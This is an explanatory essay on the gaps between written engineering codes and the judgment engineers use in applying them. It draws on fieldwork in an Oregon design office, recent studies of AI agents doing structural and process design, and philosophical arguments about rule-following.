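# What codified rules leave out when specifying tasks for AI agents in engineering

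## Engineering codes and the tasks given to AI agents

An engineering code is a written set of design rules. Its clauses set requirements such as the load a floor must carry or the share of a beam's calculated strength that a designer may rely on. Engineers in most fields work from codes, and the law requires them to where a government has adopted one. An engineer following a code still has to decide whether a clause applies to the case at hand, whether its minimum is enough, and whether a calculated result is believable. Engineers call the ability to make these decisions engineering judgment, and the text of the code does not supply it.

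AI agents have started to do some engineering work. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to complete a task, for example by writing a file, running a simulation, reading the result and trying again. People give it the rules as text, often the same clauses that engineers use. The agent may then get the rules without the judgment of the people who normally apply them. Much of the evidence on how this affects its work comes from software engineering, where automated tests can score a program easily, and these findings only partly apply to bridges and chemical plants. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) point out in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* that a company can often withdraw a faulty software release within minutes, whereas a workshop may already have built a wrongly specified pressure vessel.

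### Who writes a code and what makes it binding

Committees of experts write codes and revise them as knowledge of how structures behave improves. *Design Codes in Structural Engineering Practice and Education* (Barner and Brown, 2020), a study of an Oregon engineering office and four university courses, describes two layers of documents in the United States. The upper layer is the building code, a regulation that a state or local government administers. Most American building codes follow model texts from the International Code Council, which publishes 15 of them, including the International Building Code. The lower layer consists of technical standards for loads and for each major material. These standards are binding because the building code refers to them.

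To design a concrete beam in Oregon, an engineer starts from the Oregon Structural Specialty Code, takes the minimum loads from the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard ASCE 7, and calculates the beam's strength with the American Concrete Institute's concrete standard, ACI 318. Strictly speaking, only the first is a code, but engineers call all three codes.

### Demand and capacity

Most rules about strength require demand to be no greater than capacity. Demand is the force or stress that the loads produce in a part, and capacity is the force or stress that the part can resist.

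Shear in the same beam is the force that tends to slide one slice of it past the next. Suppose the equations in ACI 318-14, the 2014 edition, give the beam a nominal shear strength of 200 kilonewtons (kN). The engineer multiplies this by a strength reduction factor of 0.75 and may count on 150 kN. If the loads produce a shear of 140 kN, the ratio of demand to capacity is 0.93 and the beam passes the check. At 160 kN the ratio is 1.07 and the beam fails the check, even though 160 kN is below its nominal strength.

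The 0.75 is a safety factor that allows for problems such as weak concrete, careless construction, and equations that describe failure only roughly. Codes usually also multiply the expected loads by factors above one. The size of a factor depends partly on how far a committee trusts its own equations. An instructor whom Barner and Brown observed told students that ACI 318-14 keeps the factor at 0.75 because shear failure in concrete is brittle and hard to predict. The instructor added that the American highway bridge code uses 0.9 for normal-weight concrete because it has a better model of shear failure. An engineer cannot simply use the 0.9 with the ACI equation, because each factor is set for a particular model.

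The margin is the capacity left over after the check, here 10 kN, or about 7% of the limit. The safety factor is part of the rule, so every compliant design has it, but the designer decides how much margin to add. A computer can easily do this arithmetic, but the arithmetic assumes that 140 kN is the right demand, that all the loads have been counted, and that the equation suits this particular beam.

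### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A prescriptive rule specifies how to build something. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models help design building frames. The paper includes one such rule, which requires a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth. A beam with a clear span of 6 metres can therefore be at most 1.5 metres deep, and anyone can check this with a tape measure.

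A performance-based rule specifies a required result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. For example, it might limit how far each storey of a tower may shift sideways in an earthquake, whatever the proportions of the beams. To check that, someone has to choose the earthquakes, build a model of the tower and decide whether to trust the model. Jiang and colleagues run this kind of check on each finished design, using recorded ground motions that the agent did not see during design.

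Performance-based rules thus move work from the committee to the designer. In a 2013 report that Barner and Brown summarize, the Structural Engineering Institute, part of the American Society of Civil Engineers, urged code writers to move toward performance-based codes. It thought overreliance on prescriptive codes was helping to turn engineers into technicians.

The word "prescriptive" also describes a way of using a rule. In Barner and Brown's terms, people use a code prescriptively when they apply a clause to the letter without interpreting the idea behind it, and evaluatively when they judge whether and how the clause should apply. The working engineers in the study did both.

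### The engineer's seal

ACI 318-14 explicitly limits what compliance proves. Section R1.3.2 reads, "The minimum requirements in this Code do not replace sound professional judgment." U.S. licensing law makes a named person responsible for that judgment. A licensed engineer signs the final drawings and marks them with a personal seal, which has legal consequences.

Under the Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Definitions* (2025), an engineer who seals documents accepts responsibility for them. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge", which means direct control of the work, personal supervision and legal responsibility for it, and must have made the technical decisions and exercised professional judgment in everything the documents contain. The standard of care is the care and skill that other engineers ordinarily use in similar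 circumstances, at the same time and in the same locality, so complying with a code does not by itself prove that an engineer was careful enough.

The Alabama rules also exclude testing and inspection from engineering when the work follows a written standard and requires no judgment beyond comparing the materials in place with that standard. On a strict reading, a person or program that only compares numbers with the clauses of a standard is not practising engineering in Alabama.

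In North Carolina, according to the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026), an engineer in responsible charge must also know the scope, needs and limitations of the work and be able to answer questions about the decisions made in it. An engineer who seals an agent's design must therefore be able to explain choices that no person made. ASCE (2026) quotes an engineer, MacGregor, who asks "Is it yours?" about AI output that "may look fantastic".

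The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the American licensing boards belong, adopted a position on AI in 2025. Its *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) describes AI as "a tool to assist, not replace, professional judgment". Under the position, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility and must check AI output independently before they use it. NCEES does not specify how much checking is enough, and it asks the individual boards to write more specific rules.

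### How an agent receives work

An AI agent relies on what its language model absorbed in training and what somebody gives it for the job, without the experience of a career in a particular office. The written material it is given is the task specification, which consists of the brief, the rules and any documents the agent can read. The agent also gets tools, such as a simulator or a drawing program. At the end, a grader passes or fails the output. The grader may be a program, another model or a person.

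*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) sets out 26 tasks of this kind, mainly in optics. In one, the agent must design a chip component that separates light of different wavelengths into four output channels, using small optical rings tuned by electrical heaters. Better separation can require more power, and the heat from one channel can disturb the next. The specification gives the intended function, the physical constraints and the performance objective. The agent edits code and design files, runs simulations and may submit a limited number of trial designs for feedback. In one set of runs, it had two hours and 40 trials.

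The grader runs in a separate software container, where the agent cannot read or change it. It rebuilds the final design from the submitted files and checks whether the geometry, electrical connections, fabrication rules and operating limits are valid. A whole circuit can involve about 50 such checks. The grader measures performance only if the design is valid. Specialists in the field wrote the specifications and the graders, and tested each grader on deliberately invalid designs. Their judgment therefore enters the task as a list of checks they thought of in advance.

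Sometimes the grader's result also serves to train the model. Developers let the model attempt many tasks, score each attempt and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This score is the reward. Jiang and colleagues show how a building code can become one. They use it to steer a design search and not to retrain the language model, but the form is the same. For each clause that sets an upper limit, a program computes a margin:

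margin = (limit − demand) / limit

For the concrete beam above, the margin is (150 − 140) / 150, or about 0.07. For clauses that set a lower limit, the sign flips. The reward is 1 if every margin is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A frame that breaks one clause slightly gets the same 0 as a frame that breaks them all. The best design that gets a 1 is the one that needs the least concrete, so the program searches column widths from 0.30 to 2.50 metres, in 50-millimetre steps, for the smallest that passes.

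Under that objective, spare capacity is waste. An engineer who distrusts the soil report, or who expects the owner to add a floor in ten years, can choose a larger column. The formula has no term for either reason, so the agent will not account for them unless someone adds them as constraints, which requires noticing beforehand that they matter.

The choice of grader also makes a large difference. Jiang and colleagues used a physics simulation to decide whether a design complies. When they replaced it with a language model and kept everything else the same, 58% of the designs the model accepted broke the rules. This is a good argument for grading by calculation, at least where the rule limits something a simulator can compute. As an example of a requirement that doesn't, Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that experienced engineers recognize a neat, maintainable piping layout at a glance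 but have trouble writing down what makes it so.

### Two designs from 2026

In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used an agent to design the floating steel foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The agent turned plain-language requirements into a specification, then ran programs that optimized the foundation's shape and dimensions under simulated wind and waves. The resulting design uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than the 278 tonnes in an existing design that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. Its highest ratio of demand to capacity stays below 1.0, and the fatigue calculation includes a safety factor of 3.0 on a 25-year design life.

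The team submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. Its experts sent three rounds of questions, on the design rationale and stability, on strength and fatigue, and on the mooring system and extreme conditions. After the design was refined, they granted an approval in principle, which covers the concept and does not replace detailed design or inspection. The approval is a real success by the profession's own procedure, and people supplied part of the scrutiny. The agent had used an automatic score for power capacity, steel, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life to decide when to stop searching. The score did not include mooring, although the simulations calculated the tension in the mooring lines. Yu and colleagues believe the approval confirms that the score predicts what professional reviewers will accept. They also found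 a rank correlation of 0.72 between the score and a separate rule-based score on existing projects, but they submitted only their best design, so it is unknown how the experts would have judged a worse one.

In the second case, described in *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents turned a written brief for a plant making 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day into a preliminary design package. The package includes a process simulation, piping drawings, equipment data, a three-dimensional layout and a draft hazard study. The design sessions cost 224 dollars in model fees. A programmed check of the files against 466 consistency rules found no errors. No independent engineer has reviewed the design.

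Schweidtmann then asked an agent to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. In 49 minutes it updated flows, heat duties and cost estimates, and the checks again reported no errors. But the pipes and vessels were still sized for the smaller plant. Fluid would now move faster than the design allows in 36 pipes, and the checks missed this because nobody had written a rule that compares flow with pipe size. The agent noticed the problem and listed it in its report, with a warning not to trust the costs, but a person who looked only at the error count would have missed it.

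Agents had also reviewed the original ammonia design, using the same language model as the agents that designed it. Schweidtmann observes that when one agent drafts a design and another accepts it, no person has taken responsibility for it, although current codes assume that a person has.

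## How engineers use codes at work

Code writers assume that a competent person will apply the code, but few researchers have observed how people do this. When Barner and Brown began their Oregon study, they found almost no earlier research on how engineers and students apply codes. The other main researcher in this area is Julie Gainsburg, who works in mathematics education and has studied structural engineers on the job. All of this research concerns building design, and none of it involved AI agents.

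### Three months as an intern

Matthew Barner, then a doctoral student with two degrees in civil engineering, joined a private architecture and engineering firm as a part-time intern. For three months he did ordinary design work for about 16 hours a week and spent the rest of the week observing, interviewing people and photographing the code pages they used. He helped on 18 projects and closely observed 20 structural engineers. They had 0 to 46 years of experience, about ten on average, and 12 of them held professional licences. Afterwards he enrolled in four undergraduate courses over two terms, did the homework and sat the exams.

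By doing the work himself, Barner could find out where a clause left him stuck, which a survey would probably miss. The method cannot show how often that happens, because Barner and Brown picked cases that illustrated a theme and did not count how often engineers used a code one way or the other. They also recorded the engineers' decisions without checking whether the decisions were right. The firm took part because it was nearby and willing. The cases are good evidence that clauses leave such decisions open in one office's everyday work, but weak evidence about other firms and weaker still about other branches of engineering.

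Most of the code use Barner saw was routine. Engineers looked up loads, calculated demand and capacity, and followed the clauses exactly as written, often with several codes open at once. Evaluative use was occasional. Even routine use required some knowledge of local practice. For example, every engineer used the 2010 edition of ASCE 7, the standard for loads, although the students were already learning from the 2016 edition.

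### Codes in the classroom

Three of the four courses used codes, and their students applied them only prescriptively. In the concrete course, the instructor explained that ACI 318-14 has a simple equation for the concrete's contribution to a beam's shear strength, and a table of more detailed equations that may give a higher value. The instructor said that engineers who want the extra capacity can "sharpen our pencil" and use the table. No homework or exam problem required the table, so the students always used the simple equation.

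In the steel course, the equivalent choice was whether to calculate a factor called C<sub>b</sub> or take it as 1.0. The basic equation for sideways buckling assumes the same bending moment all along the beam, and C<sub>b</sub> raises the calculated strength when the moment varies. Each homework problem specified which option to use, without giving a reason. The instructor had explained the assumption in a lecture, but worried that with too many assumptions "floating around" the students could not tell which ones were important.

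*Conceptual Representations in the Workplace and Classroom Settings* (Barner, Brown and Gestson, 2019) describes a snow-load exercise from the same course. Students received the relevant pages of ASCE 7 and a form that set out the procedure step by step. The members of Barner's group mostly filled in the form individually and compared answers after each step. If the answers agreed, they went on without discussion.

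One instructor told Barner that the courses teach codes "as cookbooks, most definitely". The head of the firm's structural department remembered leaving university convinced that the code was "gospel", but said the conviction did not last long.

Homework of this kind is much like task specifications for AI agents. Whoever sets the problem has already chosen the clauses, decided that they apply and fixed most of the inputs, so a student or an agent can get full marks without showing that they could make those choices.

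### Clauses that did not settle the case

One of Barner's own tasks was to design a canopy's hip beam, the sloping beam where two faces of a roof meet. When a beam bends, one edge is in compression, and in a slender beam that edge can bow sideways while the beam twists. The American Wood Council's 2012 design standard for timber accounts for this by multiplying the bending stress the beam may carry by a stability factor of at most 1.0. The factor is 1.0, meaning no reduction, if the compression edge is "supported throughout its length to prevent lateral displacement" and the ends cannot rotate. Otherwise the engineer calculates a lower factor from the beam's dimensions and material.

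Rafters met the hip beam every 24 inches (61 centimetres). The standard does not specify how close together separate supports must be to count as support throughout the length, so Barner could not tell whether he could use the 1.0. He asked a senior engineer, who said the rafters gave more than enough support.

Barner later asked how the engineer could be so certain. The engineer described visiting a structures laboratory during a graduate course. A slender steel beam under several thousand pounds of load was starting to buckle sideways, and the instructor told someone to push on it with a yardstick, which stopped the buckling. The demonstration had taught the engineer how little force a brace has to supply, and so that ordinary rafters would be enough. Barner had the same clause and more than enough schooling to read it, but he had no sense of how strong a brace needs to be.

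The beam in the laboratory was steel and the canopy was timber, so Barner was relying on the physical principle rather than a matching case. The published part of the interview includes no calculation for the canopy. He could safely have calculated the lower factor instead, which would have taken some time and perhaps required a larger beam. His judgment saved work and material but did not make the canopy safer. A language model may well have learned from other texts that rafters at this spacing are normally enough, but it could not learn this from the clause alone.

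The 2019 paper describes a case that ASCE 7 does not cover. Two engineers were designing a roof next to a taller building, and wind could blow snow off the upper roof and pile it up on theirs. The standard has methods for such drifts and for snow that piles up against a parapet, the low wall along a roof's edge. But the taller building had a parapet, and the standard has no method for calculating how much snow blows over a parapet onto a lower roof.

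They took a sketch to a more senior engineer, who later told Barner that the two were stuck on how the equation works when they should have asked, "how does the principle apply here?" The lower roof was six storeys down. Any wind strong enough to carry snow over the edge would also carry it well away from the wall as it fell, so the engineer was willing to leave out the drift load. The engineer would include it for a roof one storey down. For three storeys the answer was "Maybe", and the engineer described a grey zone where the choice is to be conservative or find a real justification. A committee could write the answers for one and six storeys into the standard, but this engineer had no firm answer for the heights in between.

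### Going beyond the minimum

In these two cases the engineers noticed that something was missing. A minimum that is too low is harder to notice because a design that meets it passes every check.

ASCE 7 assigns each building to a risk category, and a higher category means designing for larger forces. Three engineers at the firm were discussing a project where the conditions around a neighbouring building's foundation were uncertain. One joked that the department head "drew the short straw" and had to put a seal on it. When the department head overheard, the engineer quickly said that the project was risk category II. The department head objected that a building may belong in a higher category even if ASCE 7 permits category II. Barner and Brown do not report that anyone changed the category, so the episode is evidence of how the department head thought about the standard, but not that the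 building became safer.

In a later interview, the department head gave a more serious example. On their reading, the commentary to the 2010 edition allows category II for a plant that holds toxic chemicals, as long as a spill after an earthquake would not reach the neighbours. Such a plant could still collapse, kill its workers and pollute the site. The department head imagined the public asking why nobody had designed it for a higher category, and the engineers replying, "Well we just did it to code." A program that checked the plant's category against the standard would report no violation.

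The department head was guessing about why a committee had accepted this provision, and added that most local authorities would not accept it. Local codes take precedence over ASCE 7, so the worst outcome might never arise. The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California had exposed weaknesses in the codes, which were then changed, and for that reason the department head expected the next large earthquake to expose more.

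Engineers sometimes exceed a minimum for reasons that have little to do with danger. One engineer told Barner that in early design the firm would "bump up the weights by 25%" for offices or a mezzanine, because plans change and nobody wants to redesign the structure each time. ASCE 7-10 sets a minimum live load, the load from people and furniture, of 50 pounds per square foot (2.4 kilopascals) for ordinary offices, which a 25% increase would raise to 62.5. The evidence for this habit is the engineer's own account, and Barner and Brown do not describe a project on which Barner saw it happen.

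An agent searching for the lightest design that passes would remove this 25% margin unless the brief required it and specified when in the project it stops applying.

Engineers also sometimes consider a higher standard and decide against it. The firm was designing bollards to stop a truck from ramming an airport building, and the client had asked for K4, a crash-test rating in a Federal Emergency Management Agency guide. A couple of the engineers suggested a higher rating or an added safety factor, since nobody could know an attacker's speed, weight or angle of approach, or whether the truck would carry explosives. They kept K4 because the client wanted it and the forces from a K4 impact were already hard to reconcile with the existing structure.

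On paper, this design looks the same as one by a team that never questioned the rating. The engineers had weighed an uncertain threat against a client's request and the strength of an existing building, but the crash-test table covers only the rating. The case offers no evidence on whether K4 was the right choice.

### Rules whose reasons were lost

ASCE 7 also limits the height of buildings that use certain structural systems to resist earthquakes, in one case to 160 feet (48.8 metres). An engineer at the firm had heard a talk about this limit at a 2018 conference. In the engineer's retelling, the figure for buildings with concrete shear walls came from rules about shadows in 1950s Los Angeles, a typing error then changed it, and there was "no theoretical basis for it". The engineer said the speaker had urged the audience to challenge the code.

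Barner checked the story against a 2009 article by the seismology committee of the Structural Engineers Association of California. According to the article, Los Angeles zoning had limited buildings to 13 storeys, or roughly 150 to 160 feet, since about the early 1900s. The association's first book of earthquake recommendations then used 160 feet to supplement an earlier city requirement for buildings taller than 13 storeys. The committee concluded that the limit came from city planning "rather than an explicit seismic design rationale".

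The engineer was therefore right about the main point. But the engineer gave the limit as 155 feet, and the passage that Barner and Brown quote dates the zoning rule decades earlier and mentions neither shadows nor a typing error. Anyone who had challenged the code based on this story would have had some of the facts wrong. Knowing the true origin removes one reason to trust 160 feet as an earthquake limit, but it does not show that a 200-foot building would be safe.

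Firms also have their own rules, and the reasons for them can be forgotten too. Barner, Brown and Linton (2020), in *Structural Engineering Heuristics in an Engineering Workplace and Academic Environments*, describe several from the same internship. One was to assume that an ordinary roof weighs 15 pounds per square foot. An engineer called this one of the firm's "lineages of ideas", meaning a habit that had developed over many similar projects.

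When Barner used the 15-pound figure again a week later, the engineer accepted it but wanted him to know where it came from. The engineer took out a sheet of material weights, photocopied about 20 years earlier from a joist manufacturer's manual, and added up the roofing, sheathing, shingles, insulation and ceiling, which came to 9.6 pounds. The remaining 5 pounds or so covered the framing and the mechanical and electrical equipment. With this breakdown, Barner could recognize a roof for which 15 pounds would be wrong, such as one with much heavier roofing.

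Nobody could give a similar explanation for another of the firm's rules. Its standard drawing for roof trusses allowed a concentrated load up to 6 inches from a joint without extra bracing, but a manufacturer's specification allowed only 3 inches. The senior engineer Barner asked wasn't sure where the 6 came from and thought it was probably an earlier manufacturer's limit. The engineer was comfortable with 6 inches and joked that some other manufacturer would eventually make it 2, but agreed to change the drawing to 3.

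A firm could easily give an agent its standard drawings and its sheet of weights, since both are documents, and they would fill many of the gaps that the codes leave. But like Barner, the agent would have difficulty telling when a number in the firm's rules stops being valid if it isn't given the reason for that number.

### Skeptical reverence

For *The Mathematical Disposition of Structural Engineers* (2007), Gainsburg observed and interviewed engineers at two firms to learn what authority they give to calculations. She called their attitude "skeptical reverence".

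In *Developing Skeptical Reverence for Mathematics*, Gainsburg (2012) reports that the engineers could not imagine working without mathematics, and that their profession expects a mathematical justification for the final design, yet they treated mathematical results as fallible. The mathematics was usually basic, at a level that American schools teach by ninth grade, but using it was difficult because the engineers could rarely apply a procedure unchanged. They selected and adapted procedures to fit the physical situation, and sometimes overrode them. Gainsburg argues that trusting mathematics too much or too little would create safety and economic risks.

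The engineers called engineering judgment "the ultimate authority over design decisions". Gainsburg says this judgment draws on deep knowledge of how physical things behave. She treats cost and politics, which also affect engineers' decisions, as separate from it. By that definition, the yardstick is a clear example of judgment, while keeping the client's crash rating was only partly judgment.

Engineers' belief that judgment is the final authority does not show that it should be. Gainsburg observed that engineers sometimes reached a solution by other means and then used formal mathematics to justify it. In such cases, the calculations in a project file are an incomplete record, and an agent that learns from them would see the justification but not how the engineer arrived at the design. Barner's interviews have a similar weakness, because the engineers were also explaining their decisions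 afterwards.

In another paper, Gainsburg (2013), in *Learning to Model in Engineering*, breaks mathematical modeling into six steps:

1. Identify the real phenomenon.
2. Simplify it.
3. Express it mathematically.
4. Solve the mathematics.
5. Interpret the answer in real terms.
6. Test the interpretation against reality.

A strength clause in a code mostly helps with the third and fourth steps, since it supplies an equation and its factors. Gainsburg found that the engineers' main difficulty was understanding a structure well enough to simplify it, which comes before the equation. Testing against reality is also unusually hard for them because the building does not exist yet. A few of the tasks she observed in earlier fieldwork had no known procedure.

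Engineers therefore need other ways to tell whether a result is believable. One engineer in the Oregon office told Barner that they pay less attention to exact beam sizes than to how much a change matters. If an architect widens an opening, a 5% change in load is small and a 200% change is large, and an engineer can remember that from one project to the next.

For her 2012 paper, Gainsburg interviewed ten civil engineering students and two new engineers, twice each. Students who had never worked in an office tended to assume that the numbers in their assignments were realistic. Many lacked the knowledge to judge an answer directly, so they compared it with worked examples from class, which they also assumed to be realistic. This comparison shows whether an answer resembles other exercises, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the examples. The sample is tiny and comes from a single university,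 so the study illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

The profession does not seem to teach this skill deliberately. Gainsburg's 2013 study covered 20 people, from first-year students to veterans. The veterans had no shared definition of a mathematical model, and the university program had no plan for developing modeling expertise. New engineers got small, standard parts of projects and moved on to larger, less typical ones over several years.

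### Ten kinds of engineering knowledge

Engineers bring more than judgment to a code. In a 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti divided engineering knowledge into six categories. Diane Bailey and Gainsburg studied three small firms near San Francisco and adapted his categories to structural engineering in a 2003 draft paper. Schmidt (2008) reports in a trade magazine column, *What Structural Engineers Know*, that they renamed two of Vincenti's categories and added four.

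The examples in the table come from the Oregon office, except for those on structural elements, construction and organization, which are hypothetical.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | How a device works and its usual form | A brace stops a beam from buckling by holding its edge in place |
| Structural systems criteria (Vincenti: criteria and specifications) | Measurable targets that stand for a general goal | A K4 rating for "stop a truck" |
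| Theoretical tools | Formulas and methods of calculation | The equation for a timber beam's stability factor |
| Quantitative data | Properties of materials, constants, safety factors | Asphalt shingles weigh 2.5 pounds per square foot |
| Rules of thumb and estimates (Vincenti: practical considerations) | Knowledge that people mostly pick up on the job | An ordinary roof weighs 15 pounds per square foot |
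| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking and skills of judgment | Asking what principle lies behind the snow-drift equation |
| Appropriate structural elements (added) | Choosing components that satisfy the constraints | A beam shallow enough for the architect's ceiling height |
| Construction feasibility and ease (added) | What a contractor can build economically | One bolt size throughout, so that crews cannot mix them up |
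| Organization of work (added) | The order and timing of tasks | Finishing the foundation drawings first so that digging can start |
| Engineering politics (added) | Dealing with clients, architects and contractors | Responding to a joist manufacturer whose limit differs from the firm's |

Codes contain a good deal of the knowledge in the rows on criteria, theoretical tools and quantitative data, but much less of the knowledge in the last five rows. Schmidt, a structural engineer, thinks the four added categories fit inside Vincenti's six. Merging them would shorten the list, but the codes would still leave out the same knowledge.

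Bailey and Gainsburg also recorded how often the engineers used each kind of knowledge. According to Schmidt, more than 70% of the knowledge they observed in use had come from practice, and the rest was historically established knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and codes. The figure measures how often knowledge was used, not how much depended on it. An engineer might consult a code once in an afternoon and use it to size every beam. Bailey and Gainsburg called established knowledge "the price of admission to the workplace", because engineers need it before they can learn much from practice.

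Gainsburg, Carlos Rodríguez-Lluesma and Bailey published the finished study in 2010, based on observations of 19 engineers in three workplaces. IESE's *Practice trumps theory for engineers* (2010), a summary from the business school where Rodríguez-Lluesma works, reports that engineers relied most on textbooks and manuals in the middle of a project, while knowledge from practice dominated at the beginning and the end. If this holds more widely, an agent equipped mainly with codes would be best prepared for the middle of a project, and less prepared for choosing a structural system at the start or dealing with contractors once construction is under way.

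Stacey, Eckert and colleagues argue in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* that Vincenti's scheme has no proper place for methods, by which they mean explicit instructions for achieving a specified result. In some methods the inputs fully determine the output, while in others the result depends on the skill of the person who follows the steps, as when a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates how serious each one is. The shear formula in ACI 318 is clearly of the first kind, and a performance-based check of a tower is closer to the second.

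Stacey and colleagues also cite students working in Danish companies, who reported that only experienced managers seemed to dare to use the flexibility that methods offer. The Oregon cases look similar. The interns and engineers who were unsure asked someone senior, and the person who disputed the risk category ran the department. Discretion over a code seems to depend on position as well as knowledge, so a task specification would have to state how much discretion an agent has.

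### What the clauses left out

The Oregon cases involve five kinds of omission, although Barner and his co-authors do not sort them this way. Readers tend to notice a gap in scope or sufficiency because they get stuck, as Barner did over the rafters, and can ask for help. An AI agent could do the same. The other three kinds are easier to miss, because someone can easily apply a low minimum, a limit whose origin has been forgotten, or a rating the client chose, and nothing in the clause prompts them to question it.

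| Omission | What the engineer still has to decide | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | Snow blowing over a parapet onto a lower roof | A senior engineer reasoned from the physics and left out the drift load at six storeys |
| Sufficiency | How much is enough to meet the clause? | Rafters every 24 inches as support for a timber beam | A senior engineer judged them more than enough |
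| Adequacy of the minimum | Is the permitted minimum enough here? | Risk category II near an uncertain foundation | The department head disputed it; Barner and Brown report no change |
| Reason | Why does the rule exist, and when does it stop making sense? | The 160-foot height limit | Barner traced it to Los Angeles zoning; Barner and Brown describe no design that depended on it |
| Fit with the rest of the job | Does the choice suit the client, the existing structure and later changes? | Airport bollards; 25% added to office loads | The engineers kept the client's rating for the bollards; for offices, an engineer reported adding the 25% in early design |

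## Why a written rule cannot contain everything needed to apply it

The committee behind the timber standard could settle the question about Barner's rafters by adding that supports no more than 24 inches apart count as support throughout the length. The next intern might then have to decide whether a rafter still counts as a support if its nails have split the wood. The committee could add a sentence about nails too. Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that logic cannot supply rules for applying rules, because those would need further rules. He thought judgment was a talent that can be practised but not taught.

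### The regress argument

The best-known modern version of this argument is in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player memorizes them all but may still play badly. He may not see which maxim suits the position, or he may not know how to apply it. Giving him "bridge-truths" that connect the maxims to positions would not help, because he would have to apply those as well.

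For written rules in general, the argument goes like this:

1. To follow a written rule in a particular case, someone has to settle whether the rule covers the case and what it requires there.
2. People can do this well or badly.
3. Suppose that doing it well always consists in following a further written rule.
4. Then someone has to settle whether the further rule covers the case, which takes yet another rule, and so on without end.
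5. Nobody can follow an endless series of rules.
6. But people do apply rules well.
7. So the supposition in step 3 is false, and at some point good application rests on an ability and not on a further rule.

In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) illustrates this with an instruction manual. Its reader has to know what screws and screwdrivers are and how to use them. A second manual on screwdrivers would also need a reader with some skills.

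Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar conclusion in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using the example of a pupil learning to continue number series. The pupil does well in exercises up to 1000, but when the teacher asks for the series "+2" beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, sincerely believing this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can explain the instruction again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein writes that every interpretation "hangs in the air together with what it interprets" (quoted in *The rule-following problematic*, university teaching slides, 2024).

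Wittgenstein thought people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in how they act from case to case. He therefore didn't conclude that any way of applying a rule is as good as any other. A signpost is adequate if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances, even though someone determined to misread it could follow it backwards.

### Objections to the premises

Step 1 looks false if "settle" means a conscious decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* cites Carl Ginet's 1975 objection that when people leave a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, they use their knowledge that this works without thinking about it. Similarly, an engineer who sees a beam on a drawing does not usually deliberate about whether the clause on beams applies.

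The argument still works without the assumption that people consciously decide to apply a maxim, as long as a maxim can be applied intelligently or unintelligently. Brian Weatherson revived it in this form in 2017. A person can show intelligence by applying the right maxim to a situation, even without deliberately choosing it.

The philosopher Jason Stanley replies that automatic mechanisms can end the regress by letting *knowing that* something is the case lead to action without any further skill in applying that knowledge. *Problems with Intellectualism* disputes this, arguing that the proposed solution cannot adequately explain skilful action. The dispute is about whether skill is a kind of factual knowledge. Its outcome matters little for building codes, because an automatic mechanism in an engineer's head is still not written in the code.

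Many philosophers on Stanley's side also accept that a true sentence is not enough to give someone know-how. The encyclopedia gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and tells a student, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The student now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but may still not know how to swim. These philosophers answer that the student has to grasp the proposition in a practical way, an idea critics find obscure.

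The conclusion in step 7 does not require a human follower, because the regress stops at whatever the follower can already do. A program that checks whether 140 is less than 150 needs no further rule for comparing numbers, because the processor does that directly. Carlotta Pavese has proposed modelling practical knowledge on computer programs, which break a task into operations that the system can carry out.

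How much detail a committee has to write into a rule therefore depends on its reader. For a senior engineer, "supported throughout its length" was enough. A simple checking program would need a maximum spacing, a minimum strength for each support and a way to recognize a support in the drawing file. The regress shows that every reader needs some ability that the text does not supply. It does not show which ability that is, or that only people can have it.

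### Cases the author never imagined

The regress applies even to easy cases, but the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart was interested in hard ones. His example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) set out to answer this example.

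In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture. Apart from the vagueness of words, he gives two reasons for it: lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park have chosen quiet over cars and buses, but may never have weighed quiet against children's pleasure in an electric toy car. Studying the rule more closely cannot settle the toy car case, because the lawmakers have not yet made that choice.

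Engineers are often better off than Hart's park keeper, because physical facts can settle a question that the committee overlooked. Where snow lands after blowing off a roof doesn't depend on what ASCE 7 contains. But how much risk of collapse to accept, and at what cost, is a choice like the one about the toy car. The "Maybe" for a roof three storeys down probably involved both kinds of question, because the engineer was unsure how much snow would arrive and had to decide how cautious to be.

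Guidelines for interpretation can reduce the uncertainty, but their general words also need interpreting. A lawmaker can instead fix a definition and apply it whatever happens. Hart objects that this decides future cases "in the dark". Code committees sometimes accept that drawback. Every inspector who applies the rule on a beam's span and depth gets the same answer, even for an unusual beam that the committee might have wanted to treat differently.

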